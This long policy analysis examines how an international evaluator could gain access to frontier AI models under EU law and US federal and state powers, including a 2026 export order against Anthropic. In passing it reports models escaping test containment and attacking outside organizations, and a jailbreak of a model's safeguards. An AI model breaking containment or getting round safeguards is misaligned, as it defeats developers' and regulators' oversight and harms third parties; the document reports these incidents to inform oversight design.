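On 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes a change from the "very cooperative" supervision of the previous months. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies before the EU authorities.

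The Commission asked leading developers about security, including how they would stop a person or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitored models after release. Euractiv reported that the Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. Virkkunen did not name the recipients.

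Another set of requests followed two incidents over the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews's *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarized in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

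The scientific panel contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the two companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment. They also had to say whether any case affected the EU and what they had changed as a result.

The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced a formal evaluation of any company's models. If it finds the replies insufficient, it will have met the main condition for a compliance evaluation and can order one without first opening formal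 proceedings.

The Commission has used its power to ask questions but has not yet tested its power to demand access. It is also unclear how many evaluations it could run at once. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

### Whether the Act covers accidents during tests

Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to the summer's incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, so if an unreleased model escaped from a test, a developer could argue that the Act did not cover any part of the incident. Another exemption, for models developed "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" in the text published by ETO AGORA, is less useful to developers because it hardly fits a model that a company intends to sell.

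The Commission can cite Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Its 2025 guidelines for developers also treat later work on a model as part of the same model's life cycle. On this view, a company that already sells one version in the EU cannot treat the next version as unregulated research. Stanciuc reports that the people who spoke to Bloomberg similarly suggested the incidents could show that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

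The second exemption would no longer apply to a model that was already on the EU market when the test took place, so the Commission's argument seems stronger for such a model than for a completely new one. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face incident under the Act. A company may send such a notice as a precaution, so this does not prove that OpenAI accepts the Commission's interpretation.

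The tests took place outside Europe, but that matters less than whether the developers sell there. However, the Act is concerned with systemic risk "at Union level", and a developer could argue that an attack on a few American companies posed no such risk. The Commission could answer that the same failure might next affect a European hospital or bank. It has asked whether the incidents affected the EU, so it may be looking for a more direct connection than that.

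Virkkunen said in October that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The EU courts may eventually have to decide. An AI treaty could avoid the dispute by expressly allowing the evaluator to investigate models during development, a stage that the Council of Europe convention mostly leaves out.

### Models kept inside a company, and companies that leave

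The Commission's power is less certain over a model that its developer never sells or shares. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, so a developer that uses a powerful model only for its own research may have no obligations to the Commission for that model. The Act's preamble offers some support for a wider reading. It suggests that internal use can count if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights, and it states that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. But a preamble cannot override the definition in the Act itself, and a court might refuse to extend "placing on the market" to a model that no customer can use.

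The Commission is better placed to demand access to a model that is about to go on sale. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, the computing threshold, so it may learn of the model in time to evaluate it. However, the Act does not require developers to wait for the Commission's approval, so a developer might release the model before an evaluation begins.

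A company can also avoid the Act by staying out of the European market. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) notes that AI companies arrange their operations across jurisdictions, but argues that the Act's broad scope limits their chances of evading it. For example, the Act covers some foreign companies whose AI output people use in the EU. But that rule applies to AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, and would not clearly allow the Commission to evaluate the underlying model of a developer that sold nothing in Europe.

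If a developer left the EU market after refusing access, the Commission could still fine it for the refusal. Collecting the fine would be difficult unless the company had assets in Europe, because American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines. The Commission would also have no evident way to compel access to the company's next model. Leaving would cost a large developer much revenue, so a threat to leave may not be credible in an ordinary dispute. It would be more credible if the Commission demanded something the developer valued more than its European sales, such as a copy of its model's weights.

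A developer's home state might also prevent access. An American developer could tell the Commission that the US government had forbidden it to show a model to foreigners. Companies have had to take this risk more seriously since the US export order against Anthropic in June 2026. The Act has no specific exception for this. The Commission would have to decide whether to punish a company for obeying its home state's law, and might settle for a test that the home state would allow.

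### Appointing an international evaluator as an expert

An international evaluator could use the Commission's powers if the Commission appointed it as an independent expert. The legal wording seems to allow this. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to examine an expert's ownership, governance and staff, so the term "expert" must cover organizations as well as individuals. The EU's general financial rules also open its procurement procedures to international organizations.

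The evaluator could not join the scientific panel as an organization, because panel members serve in a personal capacity and may not delegate their work, under the rules reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity* (2025). When the European Commission recruited the panel, it also required 80% of the members to come from the EU or the four countries of the European Free Trade Association. These restrictions do not appear in the rules for experts appointed from outside the panel, who could come from an organization with members around the world.

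The independence of an evaluator that had tested models under voluntary contracts would need some care, because it would have had recent dealings with most of the leading developers. The Commission must consider such contracts, but under the regulation they do not automatically disqualify an evaluator. The Commission might accept an evaluator whose contracts covered only access and secrecy, and reject one that developers had paid for the tests. It must also consider whether an expert has worked for the Commission before, which could count against an evaluator that it wanted to use regularly.

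The larger difficulty is that the evaluator, as the Commission's expert, would have to keep what it learned secret from its own member states, even though they might have created it to inform them about dangerous models. Article 78 of the Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators in other countries under a confidentiality agreement. But the evaluator is not a national regulator, so the Commission would have to send the results to each government separately, and only to those it trusted to keep them secret.

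International organizations are usually immune from national courts, so a developer might also reasonably ask who would punish an employee of the evaluator who leaked the model's weights. The evaluator could agree in its contract to waive immunity in such cases, as the head of the OPCW can for inspectors who break its secrecy rules.

Even with these problems solved, the evaluator would work for the Commission. It could not choose which model to test, demand access in its own name or fine a developer that refused. The EU could give it a firmer role by signing an agreement with it, because such agreements bind the EU's institutions. The Commission could promise to consider every request for an evaluation and to publish its reasons when it declined. Several governments with similar laws could also appoint the same evaluator. A developer would then face one set of tests for all their markets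 and would have to leave all those markets to avoid the tests.

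## The United States: voluntary testing and the laws that could compel it

Most leading frontier developers are American, so the United States matters more to an international evaluator than any other home country. Federal officials test many American models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. No federal agency has the European Commission's general power to order a developer to provide access to its model, and Congress has not authorized any agency to bring in an international tester.

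### CAISI's agreements and the June order

The main civilian tester is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has agreements with five developers, none of which would break a federal testing law if it stopped cooperating. OpenAI and Anthropic made their agreements first, promising access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those two agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes similar promises by the other three companies.

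President Donald Trump added a second route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to conduct cyber operations. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

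The review covers fewer models than the term "frontier model" suggests. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would apparently fall outside it. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release, so the government might test a version that the developer later changes.

The order provides for confidentiality and intellectual property protection, but it creates no rights a company can enforce in court. A developer worried about leaks would need to put those protections in a contract or rely on another law.

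Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer does not repeal any other statute, and the order expressly preserves agencies' existing powers. The government can therefore run a voluntary review while keeping other ways to restrict the same model.

### The unpublished framework

The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but declined to publish it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September to release it.

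De Mooy (2026), an AI policy consultant, asks in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* which capabilities bring a model into the review, what happens when the 30 days run out, who chooses the trusted partners and how a developer can appeal. About 100 organizations had early access by August, but the government had published no criteria for selecting them. The order does not rule out foreign or international bodies as trusted partners, so an international evaluator could perhaps become one if both the developer and the government agreed.

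An international evaluator could not count on reading the American results instead. De Mooy mentions reports that the administration told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments of models. The methods may need to stay secret, but the government could disclose how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and whether it restricted any models.

### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, is not among the six companies.

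*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and make a committee of independent directors responsible for the whole system.

The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to set up the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. However, Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

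The auditor mainly assesses whether a company's controls work, which may not involve testing the model directly. A developer could presumably hire an international evaluator as its auditor, if export rules allowed it. But the evaluator would depend on its contract with the developer, which could choose a different auditor the following year.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its signatories disagree about what should come next. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text mentions possible future laws, so companies that signed it have no guarantee that regulation will stay voluntary.

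### Whether the system is really voluntary

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government already licenses frontier models in practice. He relies mainly on the sequence of events in the summer of 2026. Ten days after the June order disclaimed any licensing power, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, which Anthropic then withdrew from public use. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

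Conner accepts that no single step amounts to a licensing system, but argues that officials now influence the standards, the early users and the release date together. Conner also argues that the action against Anthropic serves as a threat to other developers.

There is also reason to think the testing really is voluntary. No law penalized OpenAI for rejecting the request, and the company released the model broadly within about two weeks. Developers also have their own reasons to accept a short review. A month before the order, Ball and Frazier (2026) suggested in *Kicking the Tires* that companies might agree to testing two or three weeks before a general release, because they would not want to be blamed for a wave of cyberattacks. Ball and Frazier called the companies' agreement the biggest "if" in their proposal, but thought cooperation could help companies avoid a compulsory system.

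Conner shows that the government can make refusal risky, but not that OpenAI would have refused without that risk. Still, because OpenAI had received only a request, it had no clear decision to challenge in court. Conner would let the executive branch temporarily restrict a dangerous model, but only with public disclosure and judicial review. That would protect developers more than the present arrangement does.

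Informal pressure is a poor basis for international testing because it works only when the White House wants the test. The White House could also use the same pressure to persuade a developer to turn a foreign evaluator away.

### What existing federal powers reach

An executive order can impose duties on a company only if the Constitution or a statute gives the president the necessary power. Four existing powers come closest to allowing compulsory testing.

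| Power | Documents | Testimony | The model itself | Access for an international evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | No clear basis |
| Emergency economic powers | Yes, about transactions with a foreign link | Yes, as information given under oath | Indirectly, by making foreign sales depend on a test | Conceivable, but legally risky |
| Procurement conditions | If the contract requires it | If the contract requires it | If the contract requires it | Possible, but the company can give up the contract |
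| FTC investigations | Yes | Yes | Possibly existing files, but not new tests | Limited sharing of evidence; testing possible under a settlement |

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the government could obtain what it needed for the Korean War. Section 705 allows the president to collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including by taking sworn testimony and inspecting a company's records and property. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

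The Biden administration used this power for AI. Under an executive order of October 2023, the Commerce Department required companies to report how they trained their most powerful models, who held the weights, how they protected them, and the results of their own safety tests. The order did not require companies to let officials test the models. The reporting began by late January 2024, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey by the legal research group LawAI. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

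Lawyers disagree about how far section 705 extends. LawAI finds the main public objections to the 2024 reporting unconvincing, although it considers continuous reporting in peacetime unusual. The Commerce Department has mostly used the section for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence. Ball and Frazier argue that forcing a company to disclose a model "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities". These views are compatible because a power to demand reports need not include a power to test models.

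The government's best argument would be that weights stored on a server are records or property that officials may inspect. Even if a court agreed, the inspection would have to help carry out the Act, for example by assessing whether American industry could meet a military need. A general check for dangerous capabilities might not qualify. The section also has no procedure for transferring the inspection to an international body.

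Another part of the Act lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defence. An agency could try to use this power to buy API access for testing. That might work for a service the developer already sells, but demanding a special version without safeguards would be harder. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used the power to obtain more masks and ventilators, a use closer to the power's original purpose.

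Sharing the results abroad would raise a further problem. If a company asks for confidential treatment of information obtained under section 705, officials may not disclose it unless the president decides that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defence. A president could make that decision for a particular warning about a dangerous model, but it would be a strange basis for routine reports to an evaluator that included rival states.

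An evaluator that relied on the Act would also need Congress to keep renewing it. The 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies when the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The president can then investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, and can require people to give information about those transactions under oath.

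The Act is better suited to blocking a transaction than to compelling access to a model, but the government could use it to make testing a condition of a transaction. LawAI suggests that the government might require American developers to complete a safety evaluation before selling AI services abroad. In principle, the president could name an international evaluator to carry it out. A developer could avoid the condition by selling only to Americans or by using its model only internally.

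The legal risks are considerable. The Act exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether these include model weights. Ball and Frazier think courts would probably reject an attempt to use the Act for a general review of American companies' models. The Supreme Court has also limited the Act's reach, holding in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) that the power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to impose tariffs.

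A separate emergency provision in the Communications Act of 1934 allows the president to close or take control of certain electronic devices. LawAI considers whether it could cover the computers used for AI, but no president has used it that way, and closing a data centre would not give an evaluator a working model to test.

### Procurement conditions

The government can put almost any kind of access into a contract, including a right to inspect weights or interview staff. The president can set policies for federal purchasing if they have a reasonably close connection to an "economical and efficient" procurement system. LawAI expects courts would accept safety conditions in contracts for AI, because the connection between testing a product and buying it is easy to see.

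A broader condition would be more vulnerable to legal challenge. For example, the government might refuse to buy from a developer unless an international evaluator had tested all its models, including those the government did not use. Courts have sometimes rejected ambitious uses of the procurement power, as when several appeals courts refused to let President Joe Biden use it to make contractors' employees get vaccinated against COVID-19. Conditions on research grants would be even harder to impose, because the power to spend federal money belongs mainly to Congress.

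A developer could avoid the test by giving up its federal business. The government could increase the pressure by forbidding its other contractors to use the developer's products. Many large companies sell something to the government, so the developer could lose many customers outside government too. LawAI calls such a ban novel and aggressive but thinks it would probably survive in court.

### The FTC's subpoenas

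The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

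This goes further than LawAI expected when it saw little sign that the FTC wanted a larger role in AI safety. The FTC can bring a case if a company misleads customers in a way that matters to them. It can also bring one if a practice is likely to cause customers substantial injury, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. For an industry study, it can demand confidential business information even if it does not suspect anyone of breaking the law.

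These powers clearly cover documents and testimony. The FTC could argue that model weights are electronic records relevant to an investigation, but its subpoenas, like those of other regulators, would not compel new tests.

The FTC might obtain testing through a settlement. Most of its data security cases ended with companies agreeing to adopt better practices and undergo outside audits, and in several cases companies had to delete models built with illegally collected data. A developer could agree to years of independent testing, perhaps by an international evaluator, and would face penalties if it broke the agreement. The FTC would first need a credible case against that developer, so settlements could not replace a rule for the whole industry.

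The September accord may make such a case easier. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when no audit had taken place, the FTC could call the statement deceptive. The agency would find it harder to punish a company that openly abandoned its promise.

The U.S. SAFE WEB Act of 2006 also allows the FTC to share confidential material with foreign law enforcement agencies, and to gather evidence for them, when they investigate practices similar to those the FTC polices. The Act's definition of these agencies includes some multinational organizations made up of foreign states. An international evaluator might qualify if its treaty gave it investigative powers, but U.S. membership would complicate the argument. The evaluator would also need to be investigating something like consumer deception, and a model can be dangerous even if its developer has deceived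 no one.

### A Senate bill with a duty to hand over weights

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced in the U.S. Senate by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would create the clearest American duty for developers to give the government access to their models. Developers of systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and, on request, provide whatever the program needed, which could include code, training data and model weights.

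A developer could not release a covered system without complying, and any violation would bring a fine of at least $1 million a day. A year of refusal would bring fines of at least $365 million, compared with about $9 million under the original rate in the chemical weapons law. The duty to participate could apply as soon as a company took steps to begin training a system for commercial use, so a developer might face the fine before it tried to release the model.

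The bill does not require a model to pass its evaluation, so a company that provided everything requested could release its system even after an alarming report. The department would have to recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days. The bill also has no procedure for contesting a demand or fine and no specific protection for trade secrets. Companies would probably challenge both omissions in court.

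Updating the computing threshold would be difficult because a new definition would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. De Mooy warns that developers can improve a model substantially without using much more computation, so a fixed threshold could miss dangerous systems.

No clause gives an international body access to models or results. The program would use classified testing. It could arrange independent assessments "to the extent feasible", but those would also be classified. Foreign staff would need special permission to take part.

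The bill could even hinder voluntary testing by an international evaluator. It defines deployment as providing access "outside the custody of the developer", with no exception for testing. If a developer had refused to cooperate with the Department of Energy, sending its weights to an international evaluator could be an illegal deployment. Congress could fix this by exempting approved evaluators and allowing the department to share its results with them.

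### Audits under the Great American AI Act draft

The other main proposal is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated as a discussion draft in June. Under the draft, licensed outside auditors called "independent verification organizations" would check whether frontier developers followed the law and whether their safeguards were adequate.

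The auditors would have to make a difficult judgement, because the draft treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in specified ways. Two competent auditors could test the same model and disagree because one valued its possible medical benefits more highly.

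The draft uses the same computing threshold as the Senate bill but counts later training as well as the original run. It also limits the term "frontier developer" to companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year, so a small company with a very capable model could fall outside the definition.

The draft would give CAISI a statutory basis and have it evaluate American and foreign systems. For CAISI's work on secure development, the draft refers to public information, material that companies provide voluntarily, and the auditors' reports. This is weaker access than under the Senate bill, which expressly requires companies to hand over weights on request.

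The draft is more open to international work. CAISI would support adversarial testing and help build test environments with "allies and international partners". American officials could then cooperate with an international evaluator, but the evaluator would have no right to enter a company or use its model. The draft also excludes access for assessment from its definition of deployment, so it avoids the problem in the Senate bill. An evaluator that wanted an official role could apply for a licence as a verification organization, and the statute should say whether an international body is eligible.

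### The deadlock in Congress

Neither proposal has become law. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote after AI agents broke into outside systems, and Trahan and Obernolte were promoting their legislation as the Frontier Act. But *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson did not plan to act before the November elections. Most bills also need 60 votes in the 100-member Senate.

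Senators also considered a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on developers, let the government stop unsafe releases and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Talks between the parties had stalled by the end of September, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Democratic Senator Mark Warner tried to pass a separate safety bill by unanimous consent on 29 September, the day Trump signed the accord. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, reports that Republican Ted Cruz blocked it.

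A broader U.S. Senate draft from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, has section headings on compulsory participation and penalties that match those in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill. Compulsory participation therefore has support in both parties. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

### What the states can require

State laws already impose some duties on frontier developers, but the two best-known examples rely on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and disclose how far they used outside evaluators for a new model. A developer that used none could meet the last requirement by saying so. Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

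California officials may pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The law does not list foreign or international bodies as recipients.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires safety plans and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It creates an office to oversee developers but does not require them to give an international evaluator access to their models.

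Illinois has also legislated on AI, and a Massachusetts Senate provision deals with independent evaluators. An evaluator clause is a more promising way to secure access to models than disclosure alone. A state could require developers to have a model independently tested before selling it there, set standards for the tester, and let developers choose an international body that meets them. California would have particular influence because so many developers are based there.

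A formal arrangement between a state and an international evaluator would be harder. The U.S. Constitution forbids states from making agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent. Federal law can also displace state measures that interfere with foreign policy. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business with Burma, because it conflicted with the sanctions policy Congress had adopted.

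A neutral testing rule would be easier to defend than that law, especially if it let developers choose among American and international evaluators. It could still fail if the federal government prohibited foreign testers from accessing a model. Congress could also remove the states' power to impose such rules. The Great American AI Act draft contains a section on the "federalization" of state laws about model development, so a federal system that gave an international evaluator no access might replace a state's testing requirement.

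## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two American AI models, and their developer, Anthropic, switched both off worldwide the same evening. The order was the first US use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It would have barred most of an international evaluator's staff from using the models, although it was not about testing.

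### The letter and the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards, particularly against hacking, and was on general sale. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), American and British government testers, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch.

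Three days after the release, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic until further notice to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

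The law firm HSF Kramer reports in *License to model* (2026) that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the letter did not cover.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a "jailbreak", a prompting method that gets round a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's account, as told by Trump's adviser David Sacks. Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

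Anthropic described a much smaller incident, in which the researchers had prompted Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that at least eight other models, including the company's own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

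The public evidence favours Anthropic on the seriousness of the flaw, though the company had an obvious commercial reason to play it down. The government has published no technical evidence for its view, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. The public evidence does not settle whether Anthropic refused a reasonable request to fix the flaw.

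Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler attributed it to "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the department's model-testing office. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both Fable's original safeguards and the new ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, CAISI's findings are a weak justification for such a drastic order.

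Some observers suspected a political motive. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after a dispute over military uses of its models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that it was unclear why Commerce had singled out the company.

### What Anthropic gave in return

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable went back on sale the next day.

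Lutnick's final letter records three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if "circumstances change". Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the requirement and offers no notice, hearing or appeal.

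In its announcement, Anthropic promised government testers "expanded early access" to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, so they could examine both the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also promised to assign technical staff to help the testers and to set aside computing power for government research. Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped harmless coding requests more often.

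It is hard to tell how much of this Anthropic agreed to in order to get the models back. Lutnick's three commitments mention standards for releases, but not early access for testers. Anthropic had also let the US government test its models for nearly two years before the order, and it described its promises as partly a continuation of that work. But it offered the additional testing while trying to end an 18-day shutdown of its two best models, and would have found it hard to refuse.

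### How an "is informed" letter works

American controls on civilian technology with military uses rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. BIS usually lists the items it controls in published rules. It can act faster by privately sending one company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies at once, without public notice or comment.

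BIS has often used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Kessler told the committee that the letters do not need the formal approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The letter to Anthropic did not go through that review.

Lutnick cited two provisions. The regulation 15 C.F.R. 744.22 lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The statute 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1) allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

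Both the rule and the statute are awkward legal bases for this order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that Mythos's reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. But Commerce had never used a rule aimed at a few countries to require a licence for every foreigner. The statute requires an interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies, and in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether Commerce had completed it.

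The order reached people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The rule does not cover releases to American citizens or permanent residents, who are not foreign persons. Showing controlled technology to an Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, for example, counts as an export to India.

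### Whether remote use is an export

Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that when someone abroad uses Fable through an API, "access to capability rather than possession of technology" crosses the border. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might be trying to control: the weights, dangerous outputs, or any use of the model.

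Model weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights alone would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to fix the flaw. It would not affect ordinary customers.

Some outputs might also count as technology. The regulations define the term as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. A model that wrote working attack code for a foreign user might therefore be exporting technology. This theory supports blocking particular answers, but to justify cutting off all foreign users, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

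Lutnick's letter seems to treat any use of the model as an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that this reads the law too broadly. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. A Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

The government could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by distillation, without seeing the weights. The Harvard essay compares this with reverse engineering object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover source code from object code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. The comparison is reasonable, though less persuasive if distillation is much easier than reverse engineering. Anthropic itself has warned that DeepSeek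 and other foreign laboratories have used distillation to extract its models' abilities.

BIS's past advice is a bigger problem for the government. According to Mayer Brown, BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treating remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred. All three were still on its website at the end of June. BIS can change its interpretation, but a judge would probably expect it to explain why.

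### Legion's lawsuit and the Remote Access Security Act

No court has ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Legion built its product on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. Legion said the order had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business.

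Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also claimed that Fable and its outputs were "informational materials", which the emergency powers law exempts. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), and Anthropic itself never sued.

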